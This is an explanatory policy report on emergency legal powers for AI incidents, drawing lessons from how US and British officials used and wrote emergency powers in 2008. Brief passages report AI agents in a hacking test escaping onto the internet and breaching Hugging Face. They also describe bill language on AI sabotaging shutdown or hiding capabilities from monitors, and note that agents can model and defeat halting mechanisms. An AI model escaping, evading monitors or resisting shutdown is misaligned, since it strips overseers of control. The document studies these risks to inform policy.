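# Legal emergency powers for fast-moving AI incidents: lessons from the 2008 financial crisis

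## What is an emergency authority, and what would one do in an AI incident?

An emergency authority is a legal power that lets officials act immediately in a defined crisis and postpone or skip some of the usual procedure. Governments have long held such powers over banks, aircraft and railways. Whether they need one for artificial intelligence became a practical question in June 2026, when the US government ordered the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off every customer to comply. The 2008 financial crisis offers a much longer record of emergency powers in use. Officials stretched old laws, Congress wrote a new one in about two weeks, and legislators later narrowed some of these powers.

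### The parts of an emergency authority

The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2019) describes an emergency as sudden, dangerous and in need of an immediate response that ordinary rules may not provide. It also raises a question of perception, which is who decides that the emergency exists. A law that grants emergency authority has to answer that question. It must also specify who may act, the trigger (the facts or finding that must exist first), what those officials may order, for how long, and who reviews the order afterwards.

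The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives that July, is one example of an emergency authority, though it is not law. It would empower the Secretary of Homeland Security to act through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A finding that a "covered incident" has occurred would trigger the power. Covered incidents include an AI system sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut it down, hiding its capabilities or actions from a monitor, or, through unintended conduct, killing at least ten people or doing $100 million of damage. They also include any "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. That definition is so broad that, read literally, it could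 cover fairly ordinary misbehaviour.

Once the Secretary makes the finding, the bill allows any order proportionate to the incident, from suspending particular accounts to shutting the system down. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company may also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The Secretary must report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report. It also sets no expiry date for the order, so a shutdown would last until the Secretary lifted it or a court struck it down.

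An expiry date, which lawyers call a sunset, can apply to a single order or to the whole power. For example, the President's power to control some wages and prices under the Economic Stabilization Act of 1970 expired automatically in 1974.

Most American emergency powers have no such date. They are standing authority, already in law before a crisis begins. In 1973 a Senate committee found some 470 such provisions, most of them dormant until the President declared a national emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service. Since 1976 the President has had to make that declaration formally and name the statutes it activates. Congress can instead legislate during the crisis, which lets it fit the power to the facts but takes days or weeks. Presidents have also acted first and looked for authority later. In the spring of 1861, with Congress out of session, Abraham Lincoln blockaded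 southern ports and enlarged the army. In July he told legislators that he trusted them to ratify what he had done, and they ratified the enlargement of the forces.

### Support, stop orders and the course of 2008

An emergency power can support a firm or restrain it. A central bank can support a failing bank by lending to it, and a finance ministry can do so by guaranteeing its debts. A government can restrain a firm with a stop order, which is a binding order to cease an activity. Officials sometimes take control of a firm, which falls between support and restraint, as American regulators did with several lenders in 2008.

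The table draws on the New York Fed's *Financial Turmoil Timeline*. It also uses The Christian Science Monitor's *Timeline on the Great Recession* for the size of the Lehman bankruptcy and the signing of the rescue law.

| Date in 2008 | What happened | Kind of action |
|---|---|---|
| March 14–16 | The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, lends to the investment bank Bear Stearns through JPMorgan Chase, which agrees to buy it for $2 a share, later $10 | Support |
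| July 11 | The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, takes over the lender IndyMac | Takeover |
| July 13 | The Fed authorises loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giants of mortgage finance | Support |
| September 7 | The government takes control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Takeover |
| September 15 | The investment bank Lehman Brothers files the largest bankruptcy in US history | No rescue |
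| September 16 | The Fed lends $85 billion to the insurer AIG | Support |
| September 19 | The Treasury guarantees money market funds and calls for a plan to buy troubled assets; the securities regulator bans short selling (betting on a fall in price) in 799 financial stocks | Support and a stop order |
| September 25 | Regulators close the savings bank Washington Mutual | Takeover |
| September 29 | The House of Representatives votes down the Treasury's plan; officials invoke the systemic risk exception, which lets them set aside the rule that a failed bank must cost the insurance fund as little as possible, to help the bank Wachovia | Support |
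| October 3 | The House passes a revised plan and President Bush signs it, creating the $700 billion Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) | New law |
| October 14 | The Treasury announces that it will put $250 billion of capital into banks, and nine large ones agree to take it; the FDIC insures banks' senior debt | Support |

Two weeks passed between the Treasury's call for a plan and the President's signature. In that time, officials used existing laws to guarantee the money market funds, close Washington Mutual and arrange help for Wachovia. Two weeks is quick for a legislature but too slow for an incident that unfolds over a weekend, which is the clearest argument for having some standing authority in place.

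### How a frontier model reaches its users

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Training one gives the developer a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough processors can run the model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes the data centres this takes, which house tens of thousands of specialised chips and which many developers rent from cloud companies because building their own costs so much.

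Customers of a closed model never receive its weights. They send requests over the internet to a data centre, where a server runs the model (a process called inference) and sends back the answer. So a developer can withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of people by refusing their requests.

Cutting off access to an AI model can mean closing several channels. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, listed it as available through the company's own website, its coding tool, its interface for programmers, and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2026), sold the model in two ways, through Bedrock, which keeps customers' data within Amazon's infrastructure, and through a separate platform that Anthropic operated while Amazon handled billing and logins. Three days after the release, Anthropic had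 to ask Amazon to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

This arrangement leads to two kinds of stop order. A compelled model withdrawal requires the developer to end access to a model already in use. A compute suspension cuts off the processors or cloud service that an AI system trains or runs on. Because officials could send this order directly to the cloud company, it would work even if the developer refused to cooperate. It would also work on a model still in training, which has no users to cut off.

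It is also less precise, because a cloud company cannot see the details of what a customer is doing without access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues judge that the company could probably tell training from inference using what it knows about billing and hardware use. Where the developer owns the data centre, as Google does, there is no separate company to instruct.

Both orders assume that the weights are in a known place. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that shutting down an AI system confined to data centres would be relatively straightforward, but doubts that anyone could shut down one that had spread across personal computers. The options it lists for that case include switching off parts of the electrical grid. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, also points out that a US order would have much more trouble reaching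 a model outside US jurisdiction, and that the government might need sanctions or other remedies under international law instead.

### Misuse, loss of control and discovery before harm

The orders officials would want to give depend on what has gone wrong. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes two routes to catastrophe. In one, malicious people use a model to learn how to build weapons of mass destruction. In the other, an AI system evades its creators and gathers resources for itself.

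In the more familiar case, people misuse a model that works as designed, and the natural first step is to suspend the accounts involved. Withdrawing the model for everyone makes sense only if the attackers can keep coming back, for instance because they have found a reliable way past its safeguards.

Loss of control concerns agents, AI systems that act through tools such as browsers and code instead of only answering questions. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability found a way to communicate with each other and escaped onto the open internet. Seven hundred of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face halted the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. During those four days, an official with full emergency authority would not have known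 which developer to name in an order. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study that recounts the episode, calls for emergency powers over cloud infrastructure.

It is also unclear whether the Lieu bill would have applied, because its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens in structured testing, and these agents began inside a test and ended outside it. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that companies' published safety frameworks set no clear threshold for when such an event should trigger an emergency response.

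Sometimes a tester finds that a model can do something dangerous, or that its safeguards have a hole, before anything has gone wrong. The June 2026 withdrawal was one such case. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) defines an incident broadly enough to cover it. Before releasing a frontier model, developers would write a "national security case" setting out their claims about its safety, and any event that weakens one of those claims would be an incident. They would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency could then coordinate containment. This would catch danger early, but it would mean acting on a prediction. The Lieu bill requires that an incident "has occurred", so a newly found flaw that nobody had exploited would probably fall outside it.

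In such a case, the most useful first order may be a demand for information. A British proposal from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, as summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon, would let ministers obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and, only if necessary, restrict access to a model.

The value of a new legal power also depends on the kind of incident. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 entries in a public database of AI harms, kept 1,213 of them, and found that in roughly 80 percent nobody stopped the system. In cases of deepfakes, fraud and similar harms, someone could usually have intervened, but nobody had clear legal authority. In cases involving physical harm or autonomous agents, what was missing was mostly the technical means to intervene. Machine coding of press reports and similar sources is rough evidence, but if the split holds, an emergency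 law would do more against misuse than against an escaped agent.

### Why compare AI with 2008?

Officials in the financial crisis had to act quickly and on poor information. Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on a Monday, and the Federal Reserve was lending to AIG the next day. In August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas had frozen three of its funds because it could not value the mortgage assets in them, and a regulator was unlikely to do better. Few enough firms mattered that the Treasury could start its capital plan with nine banks. Frontier AI also depends on a few developers and cloud companies, and the London policy institute Chatham House observes that private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail.

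Chatham House takes a different view of what officials knew in 2008. It counts the crisis as one of clear causation, because officials understood how panic spreads from one bank to the next. The two views are compatible, since regulators knew the mechanism but not the size of any particular firm's losses. With AI, experts still dispute the mechanism. Chatham House also credits the 2008 response to established central banks and finance ministries with suitable staff and monitoring systems, and to harm that struck all the major economies at once, giving them a reason to cooperate. AI institutions are younger and depend heavily on agreements with developers for access, and an AI incident might well hurt one country and benefit its rival.

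The larger difficulty is that officials in 2008 mostly provided money, whereas emergency powers over AI would mostly be used to forbid things. AIG needed its loan, and a firm in that position has little reason to contest the lender's legal authority that night, so a rescue with a weak legal basis can last long enough to work. A developer under a stop order has a strong reason to contest it, and the order also affects customers who may have built their business on the model. Moral hazard (the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear or contain the consequences) would also have to arise differently, because a rescue spares a firm its losses while withdrawing its model imposes them.

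An AI system, unlike a financial asset, may also resist being stopped. Perez stresses that a capable agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat it. Banks can hide losses and lobby regulators, but the loans themselves cannot resist being called in, so the financial record does not show how an order would fare against that kind of resistance. The 2008 crisis does provide evidence on how officials read old statutes under pressure and how fast a legislature can write new ones. The short-selling ban and the few other prohibitions also provide evidence on what happens when a government tells a market to stop.

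## How far did officials stretch old laws when the 2008 panic began?

When the panic spread beyond ordinary banks, American officials relied on three laws that Congress had passed in 1932, 1934 and 1991, mostly with other emergencies in mind. They stretched the wording furthest when they bought mortgage assets through a shell company, took most of an insurer's shares and guaranteed the debts of healthy banks. They also said that one of these laws was too narrow to let them save Lehman Brothers, but there is little evidence for that in the record.

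### What the three powers allowed

| Power | Trigger | Who had to agree | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act (1932, widened in 1991) | "Unusual and exigent circumstances"; a borrower unable to get adequate credit from banks; a loan "secured to the satisfaction" of the lender | At least five members of the Fed's Board, and the regional Reserve Bank making the loan | Credit for businesses that banks had turned away; after 1991, for securities firms too |
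| Exchange Stabilization Fund (1934) | No emergency required, but the transaction had to serve stable exchange rates | The Treasury Secretary, with the President's approval | Defending the dollar's value against other currencies |
| Systemic risk exception (1991) | Handling a bank at least cost would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and help would avoid or reduce the harm | Two-thirds of the FDIC's board, two-thirds of the Fed's Board, and the Treasury Secretary after consulting the President | Bank failures too dangerous to handle in the cheapest way |

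Section 13(3) is a single paragraph. The version on the Federal Reserve's website in August 2008 let a Reserve Bank "discount" notes for "any individual, partnership, or corporation". Discounting a note means buying an IOU for a little less than its face value, which amounts to making a loan.

*The Political Origins of Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act* (Sastry, 2018) recounts how Congress wrote that section in a week. In July 1932, legislators were about to let a government lending corporation make loans to almost anyone. Charles Hamlin, a member of the Fed's Board, thought such a power belonged to the Fed. He telephoned Senator Carter Glass on a Saturday and then mailed him a draft. On Monday Glass attached the proposal to a small road-spending bill, and by the following Saturday both houses had approved the final version. Hamlin hadn't consulted his colleagues, who complained that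 they had had no time to study it. The Senate gave the power a two-year sunset, but Glass removed it in the final negotiations, making the power permanent.

Sastry concludes that the drafters wanted the Fed to lend to ordinary businesses, such as merchants in areas where every bank had closed. The Board at first read its new power narrowly, accepting only the kinds of short-term IOU that its member banks could already bring to it and ruling that "corporations" did not include banks. During the bank failures of March 1933, President Roosevelt's secretary asked the Board to reconsider that ruling, and it refused. By 1936 the Reserve Banks had made 123 loans worth a total of $1.5 million. The largest, for $300,000, went to a typewriter manufacturer.

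With the 1987 stock market crash in mind, Congress loosened the clause in 1991 by deleting the limit on which IOUs the Fed could accept. Senator Chris Dodd explained that this would let the Fed make fully secured loans to securities firms if the financial system was in danger of collapse. A loan to an investment bank in 2008 therefore matched what Congress had wanted in 1991, though not what it had wanted in 1932. A loan to an insurance company didn't closely match either purpose, although the words "any individual, partnership, or corporation" plainly covered insurers.

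The Gold Reserve Act of 1934 created the Exchange Stabilization Fund while the United States was cutting the dollar's value in gold. The law lets the Treasury Secretary deal in gold, foreign exchange and "other instruments of credit and securities". That list is so wide that the real limit on the fund is its purpose.

The systemic risk exception came with much more procedure. According to *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, legislators adopted the least-cost rule for failing banks after the savings and loan crisis, when critics accused regulators of letting losses to the deposit insurance funds grow. The rule applies even if uninsured depositors and other creditors lose money. Three agencies must agree to use the exception to set it aside. The Treasury Secretary must then notify Congress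 in writing and keep a record of the reasons for GAO to review. The FDIC has to recover any losses through a special charge on the industry.

### Bear Stearns and the shell company

The Fed first used Section 13(3) for a failing firm on Friday, March 14, 2008, when it lent $12.9 billion to Bear Stearns through JPMorgan Chase. That Sunday it agreed to lend JPMorgan $30 billion against Bear's assets so that the bank would buy Bear. The loan was nonrecourse, so if JPMorgan didn't repay it, the Fed could take the assets but could not pursue JPMorgan for the rest. On March 24 the Fed replaced this arrangement with a $29 billion loan to a new company, Maiden Lane LLC, to buy and hold the assets.

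The legal argument for this loan was that Maiden Lane was a company, it couldn't have borrowed such a sum from a bank, and its assets secured its debt. But Maiden Lane existed only to receive the loan and had no other business from which to repay it, so if the assets lost enough value, the Fed would bear the loss much as an owner would. In substance, the Fed had bought a portfolio of Bear's assets, and Section 13(3) contains nothing about buying assets. The Fed still used the same arrangement twice more that November, lending up to $22.5 billion and up to $30 billion to two other Maiden Lane companies that bought assets connected with AIG.

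The Fed also opened the Primary Dealer Credit Facility in March to lend to primary dealers, the securities firms that trade directly with it. This facility became central to the argument over Lehman.

### Could the Fed have lent to Lehman?

Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, has repeatedly said that the Fed wanted to save Lehman but legally could not. A loan had to be "secured to the satisfaction" of the Reserve Bank, and in his account Lehman's collateral fell well short of the cash it needed. In 2010 he told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up, that a rescue would have meant "breaking the law".

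The economist Laurence Ball tested this account against Lehman's financial statements and the records that the commission and a court-appointed bankruptcy examiner had obtained by subpoena. Ball (2016), in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, began with the worst case. Lehman owed about $570 billion, of which $115 billion was long-term debt that it did not have to repay for at least a year. If every other creditor had demanded payment at once, and Lehman had been unable to sell anything, it would have needed to borrow:

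$570 billion − $115 billion = $455 billion

Lehman's assets were worth about $570 billion, and it could have pledged all of them to the Fed once it had paid off its secured lenders. That was $115 billion more than the largest loan Lehman could have needed. The assets would have had to be worth about a fifth less than Ball assumed before they failed to cover that loan.

Lehman reported a net worth of $28 billion at the end of August. Other financial institutions thought it had overvalued its property and private equity by $15 billion to $30 billion, which would put its true net worth between minus $2 billion and $13 billion. So Lehman may have been slightly insolvent, but that alone would not have exhausted the collateral, because the holders of long-term debt couldn't demand their money yet.

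Ball also estimated that Lehman would probably have needed $88 billion to keep operating for some weeks or months. The firm had at least $131 billion of assets acceptable as collateral at the dealer window. The Fed lent on that scale to other firms. Ball reports that Morgan Stanley's borrowing from the Fed peaked at $107 billion two weeks after Lehman failed.

The Fed instead restricted Lehman's use of the window. It refused to lend to the firm's London arm, and it lent to the New York arm only against assets that had been on that arm's own books on Friday, September 12, which stopped Lehman from gathering collateral from the rest of the group. On the afternoon of September 14, Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's general counsel, told executives of Lehman's parent company to file for bankruptcy by midnight. The Fed had no legal power to order a bankruptcy, but the parent had guaranteed many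 of the London arm's debts, so the Fed's refusal to lend to London left the parent with no good alternative. On September 21, after the parent had gone bankrupt, the Fed opened the window to the London arms of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch.

Some economists doubt parts of this reconstruction. Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* questions whether Lehman was solvent, whether officials had authority to lend to an insolvent firm, and whether a rescue would have limited the crisis. The wording of the statute supports Ball on the second point, because Section 13(3) had no solvency test in 2008. His arithmetic is more open to challenge. His worst case treats the assets of dozens of legal entities in several countries as a single pool that Lehman could have pledged to the Fed, which might have been hard to arrange over a weekend. Ball also calls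 his $88 billion estimate speculative, so his conclusion that a loan would have carried "negligible risk" is probably too confident.

The officials' conduct is stronger evidence against their account. Fed staff had studied Lehman's need for cash, and ways to meet it, since March. Ball found little in the surviving record of those discussions about whether the firm had enough collateral, and nothing about whether Section 13(3) allowed a loan. Eight days after the bankruptcy, Bernanke told Congress that the Fed and the Treasury had "declined to commit public funds" because investors had had time to protect themselves. He first cited inadequate collateral on October 7, and later said he regretted not being more straightforward in September. When the commission asked him in writing for the size of the collateral shortfall in dollars, he didn't provide it. Baxter testified that the Fed had "never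 seriously considered" a loan to Lehman's parent company.

Also on October 7, the Fed announced that it would buy commercial paper, the short-term IOUs that companies issue to raise cash. The Fed's lawyers wrote a memo to justify the programme, the only one of their Section 13(3) memos that Ball could find in public. They advised that a Reserve Bank had "extremely broad" discretion over what counted as satisfactory security, and could accept collateral worth less than the loan or even rely on an insurance fee. The Board's general counsel, Scott Alvarez, later summarised the test as being "pretty confident you will be repaid". Under that reading, a shortfall in Lehman's collateral would not by itself have made a loan illegal.

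Legal scholars disagree about whether the clause was so open. Philip Wallach objects that such a reading would make the Fed a "de facto fiscal authority", as Peter Conti-Brown reports on the law blog Notice & Comment. Unelected central bankers could then put public money at risk without a vote in Congress. Conti-Brown calls the supposed legal barrier "pure spin" in a passage that appears in Equitable Growth's *Lehman Brothers Once Again…*, and points out that the clause offers no obvious way for a court to review the Fed's choice. Wallach's worry is a good reason to write a tighter law, but the law as it stood in 2008 made the Reserve Bank's own satisfaction the test. It is hard to see how a Reserve Bank that declared itself satisfied with Lehman's assets would have broken that law.

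So the Fed very likely had a lawful way to try to save Lehman, though nobody can know whether the firm would have survived. Ball attributes the Fed's refusal to fear of a political backlash and to officials' failure to foresee the damage. He also finds that Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson in practice made the decision, although Section 13(3) gave the Treasury no role.

### AIG's loan and its price

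On Friday, September 12, AIG's executives told the New York Fed that the company would run out of cash in five to ten days, but it had only four. A group of banks drew up terms for a $75 billion loan, then withdrew on the evening of September 15, partly because of the panic that followed Lehman's bankruptcy. The next day the Fed's Board authorised an $85 billion credit line.

The terms were harsh. AIG pledged all its assets, including its shares in its insurance subsidiaries. It paid interest 8.5 percentage points above the rate at which banks lent to each other, and it gave the government a 79.9 percent stake in the company.

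The loan itself had a reasonable basis in the text of Section 13(3), since AIG was a corporation, no bank would lend to it, and it offered a great deal of security. The shares were harder to justify, because the section provided for interest rates but did not mention taking ownership of the borrower. The Fed's best argument was that the section made these loans subject to whatever "limitations, restrictions, and regulations" the Board chose. But a power to set conditions on a loan does not clearly include a power to acquire four-fifths of a company, and AIG shareholders later sued over the acquisition.

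The loan also weakens Bernanke's distinction between the two firms. He described AIG's loan as adequately secured and Lehman's collateral as inadequate. Within about three weeks AIG needed up to $37.8 billion more from the Fed, and in November the Treasury invested another $40 billion in it. These later rescues show how much "satisfactory" depended on judgement, though they don't prove that the first loan was badly secured, since markets had deteriorated in the meantime. Ball's Freedom of Information Act request for the Fed lawyers' memos on AIG and Maiden Lane failed.

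### Guarantees for money funds and banks

Lehman's bankruptcy started a run on money market funds, which take savers' cash, lend it for short periods and aim to keep every share worth $1. One, the Reserve Primary Fund, held $785 million of Lehman's commercial paper and had to cut its share price to 97 cents. Over several days customers withdrew about $350 billion from money funds, a tenth of the funds' assets. The funds then bought less commercial paper, and companies that relied on selling it had trouble raising cash.

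Neither the Fed nor the FDIC insured money market funds. On September 19 the Treasury guaranteed them, with up to $50 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund as backing. It argued that the run on the funds was straining markets around the world and making exchange rates more volatile, so stopping the run would help to stabilise exchange rates. That link was the weakest part of the legal argument, because American savers held these shares in dollars and almost any serious financial trouble will move exchange rates somewhat. If that is enough, the purpose written into the 1934 law hardly limits the Treasury. The law also gives a power to "deal in" securities, and a guarantee does not fit that wording well.

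The $50 billion was small relative to the guarantee it backed. By Ball's figures, money market funds held about $3.5 trillion, so it would have covered losses of less than one and a half cents on the dollar, about half of what Reserve Primary's shareholders faced. The guarantee worked because it persuaded savers to leave their money in the funds.

The systemic risk exception was first used in a case much closer to its purpose. According to an FDIC timeline, two large lenders refused to make overnight loans to Wachovia on Thursday, September 25. By Monday the three agencies had approved an exception so that Citigroup could buy Wachovia's banking business. Citigroup would bear the first $42 billion of losses on a $312 billion pool of loans, and the FDIC would cover the rest. Four days later Wachovia agreed to merge with Wells Fargo instead, without government help, so the FDIC never paid anything.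 Officials told GAO that the announcement had nonetheless helped Wachovia stay open that Monday.

The second use went much further. On October 14 the FDIC offered to guarantee the whole banking industry's new senior debt, which ranks first for repayment. It also removed the limit on deposit insurance for accounts that paid no interest, such as business payroll accounts. Banks had almost stopped lending to each other, and the gap between the rate they charged each other and the rate on short-term Treasury bills had passed four percentage points. The agencies argued that if they waited to handle failures one at a time, at the lowest cost, each failure would frighten creditors away from the next bank. They were partly guessing, because the FDIC feared that uninsured depositors were leaving in large numbers but wasn't tracking those withdrawals and relied on anecdotes from banks and their supervisors.

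The exception lifts a rule about the cost of helping troubled banks, so it isn't obvious how it applied to healthy ones. The guarantee also covered banks' parent companies and some affiliates, which the FDIC does not insure. GAO found "some support" for the agencies' reading of the law, but enough doubt that it advised Congress to clarify it.

GAO also found that officials could get some of the benefits of the exception without formally using it. In January 2009 the FDIC announced that it would share losses on a pool of Bank of America's assets, under a guarantee covering up to $118 billion. The bank later asked to end the arrangement, but still paid the government $425 million in recognition that the announcement had raised confidence in the bank. The Treasury Secretary never made the finding that the exception required, so the Treasury did not have to notify Congress or record its reasons,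 and GAO did not have to review the decision.

### What the vague wording bought, and what it cost

Vague wording let officials help kinds of firm that the drafters had not considered. The Fed made $1.5 million of loans under one emergency lending clause in the 1930s, and had more than $700 billion outstanding under the same clause in late 2008. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve*, a report on emergency lending, counts six broad programmes, one of which nobody used, and special help for four individual firms. If Congress had tried in 1991 to list the institutions that might need emergency credit, it would probably have included investment banks, but it might well have left out an insurer that had sold protection against losses on mortgage securities.

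It is less clear that vague wording made officials faster. The systemic risk exception required written recommendations from the FDIC and Fed boards, each backed by a supermajority vote, and approval from the Treasury Secretary in consultation with the President. The agencies completed these steps for Wachovia over a weekend. To lend to AIG, the Fed needed only its own Board's approval, and it acted within a day of the banks' withdrawal. Both processes were quick enough, which suggests that a law can require several approvals and written reasons and still work in an emergency, at least when the officials already know each other and have been watching the firm for months.

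Stretching the law left outsiders unable to tell what it permitted. Between March and September the Fed used one paragraph to rescue Bear Stearns and AIG, and later cited the same paragraph as its reason for letting Lehman fail. Creditors could not have predicted this from the text. Congress could not easily hold anyone responsible for the Lehman decision either, because the test was whether the lender itself was satisfied, which could justify refusing a loan as easily as making one. Graham Steele of Stanford's business school argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Emergency Guarantee Authority* for one well-designed power with proper oversight, in place of separate programmes "stretched to their legal breaking points". Congress instead narrowed all three powers.

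This record suggests that an AI law should describe the danger broadly but set out an exact procedure for acting on it. A list of known failures would soon go out of date, much as a list of vulnerable financial firms would have. But developers would need to know what conduct could lead to a shutdown, and they could not learn that from a broad description. The law should also require officials to record their reasons when they consider an order and decide against it. After the Bank of America episode, GAO similarly recommended that the Treasury explain in writing why it had not made a finding to support help that regulators had already announced. In Lehman's case, a memo written that weekend with an estimate of the collateral would have settled much of the dispute.

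## How were new emergency powers written during the 2008 crisis?

Existing laws did not give officials all the powers they needed, and three times in 2008 a government asked its legislature for new emergency powers. In February the British Parliament passed a law in three days that let the government take over failing banks. In July Congress took two and a half weeks to let the US Treasury fund Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and in the autumn it took just under two weeks to create the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). All three laws gave the new powers an expiry date. Limits on the purposes of the powers were harder to write quickly, and the Treasury dropped the main one from its TARP proposal within a day of the first draft.

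### Britain's three-day law

Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, suffered a run on its deposits in September 2007 and survived on loans from the Bank of England. On Sunday, February 17, 2008, the government announced that it would nationalise the bank after failing to find an acceptable buyer. Britain then had no permanent regime for dealing with failing banks, according to official notes, republished by Better Regulation, on a later law. Ministers introduced a bill that Tuesday, and it became law that Thursday.

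The *Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008*, which Parliament passed in three days, gave the Treasury very wide powers over any British deposit-taker, not only Northern Rock. The Treasury could transfer a bank's shares or business to the state or to a private company if it thought this "desirable", either to avert a serious threat to the financial system or to protect the public interest in a bank that the state had already helped. It could also set aside any statute or rule of law that stood in the way, suspend legal proceedings, and backdate an order to the moment it had announced its plans.

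Parliament kept more control over compensation than over the takeover. A takeover order took effect immediately, although either House could annul it afterwards. The Treasury then had three months to make a second order on compensating the shareholders, and both Houses had to approve that order in advance. The order could leave the sum to an independent valuer, whose decision could be appealed to a tribunal. If the tribunal found the valuation unreasonable, it could send the valuation back but could not set its own figure.

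The valuer also had to assume that the state had withdrawn all support from the bank and would offer no more. This is a fair assumption, since shareholders would otherwise be paid for value that public money had created. But a bank that has depended on state loans for months is unlikely to be worth much without them, so the valuer had less freedom than the word "independent" implies.

The power to take over banks expired after one year, though existing orders stayed in force. The Treasury used it again that autumn on Bradford & Bingley, another mortgage lender, and on the British arms of two Icelandic banks. The government had begun consulting on a permanent replacement in January 2008, before the nationalisation. According to the law firm CMS, in *The Banking Act 2009* (2009), Parliament enacted the replacement on February 12, 2009, and its main provisions were due to take effect nine days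 later, as the old powers lapsed. The expiry date set a deadline, which ministers probably met because they had already started the work.

### The power Paulson hoped not to use

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed about half of America's mortgages. As their share prices collapsed in July 2008, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked Congress for the power to buy their debt and shares. The Housing and Economic Recovery Act (HERA) granted it on July 30. Before using the power, he had to determine that a purchase was necessary to stabilise markets, keep mortgages available and protect taxpayers. The power lasted until the end of 2009, and only the national debt limit capped how much Treasury could spend. It was part of a larger housing package that also helped struggling homeowners and communities hit by foreclosures (Shah, 2009).

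Senator Jim Bunning complained that Paulson wanted a "blank check", according to the Associated Press' *Paulson sees mortgage assistance as backup* (2008). Paulson told the Senate Banking Committee that he wanted the power only as a backup. He compared it to a bazooka that you may never have to take out if people know you have it. The lack of a dollar limit was central to this idea. Fannie and Freddie had to keep borrowing from investors, who would keep lending if they believed the Treasury could cover any loss. With a fixed limit, investors would have had reason to work out whether it was enough.

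The plan failed within weeks. On September 7 the companies' regulator took control of both, and the Treasury promised each of them up to $100 billion in return for preferred shares, which rank ahead of ordinary ones. One significant reason the regulator gave was that investors were still demanding high interest rates on the companies' securities, according to Murphy and Webel (2008) of the Congressional Research Service in *Proposal to Allow Treasury to Buy Mortgage-Related Assets to Address Financial Instability*. HERA allowed the Treasury to help but did not commit it to helping, and shareholders had good reason to fear that a rescue would wipe out most of their investment. The guarantee of money market funds later that month was a firm promise, and it did persuade savers to keep their money in them.

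### From two and a half pages to a statute

In an April memo called "Break the Glass", two Treasury officials sketched a $500 billion programme to buy mortgage assets from banks. But the proposal that reached congressional leaders on September 20 was only two and a half pages long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bailout tab*. The finance blog Calculated Risk (2008) published the text in *Bailout Proposal*. The proposal let the Treasury Secretary buy "mortgage-related assets" from any financial institution headquartered in the United States, on whatever terms he chose, and made his decisions "non-reviewable" by any court or agency.

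Paulson told senators that Congress had to act quickly to avoid a series of bank failures and frozen credit markets. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), also give a practical reason for keeping the courts out, which is that banks would hesitate to sell assets to the Treasury if a judge might later reverse the sale. Even Barney Frank, the Democrat who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, barred court review in his draft, according to the ABA Journal's *Bush Bailout Plan Would Protect Treasury Secretary from Lawsuits*. His Senate counterpart, Chris Dodd, proposed letting courts set aside arbitrary or unlawful decisions, and Congress adopted Dodd's standard.

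The table compares the first draft, as Murphy and Webel describe it, with the *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (EESA), which President Bush signed on October 3.

| | Treasury draft, September 20 | EESA, October 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Buy mortgage-related assets, with regard to market stability and "protecting the taxpayer" | Restore liquidity and stability, while protecting savings and home values, preserving home ownership, promoting jobs and growth, and maximising taxpayers' returns |
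| Instalments | None: up to $700 billion outstanding at any one time | Same total, but $250 billion at once, $100 billion more if the President certified a need, and $350 billion after he sent Congress a plan, unless Congress blocked it |
| Court review | None | Courts may set aside arbitrary or unlawful decisions, but may issue almost no injunctions |
| Oversight | Reports to Congress after three months and then twice a year | More reports, plus a board of senior officials, a congressional panel, a special inspector general and audits by GAO |
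| Sunset | Two years | End of 2009, which the Secretary could extend to two years |

Some of these changes were weaker than they look. Congress shortened the sunset, but the Secretary could restore the original two years just by sending a written certification. The oversight board reviewed the Secretary's decisions, and the Secretary sat on it. (How the oversight bodies performed belongs with the later record of the 2008 powers.)

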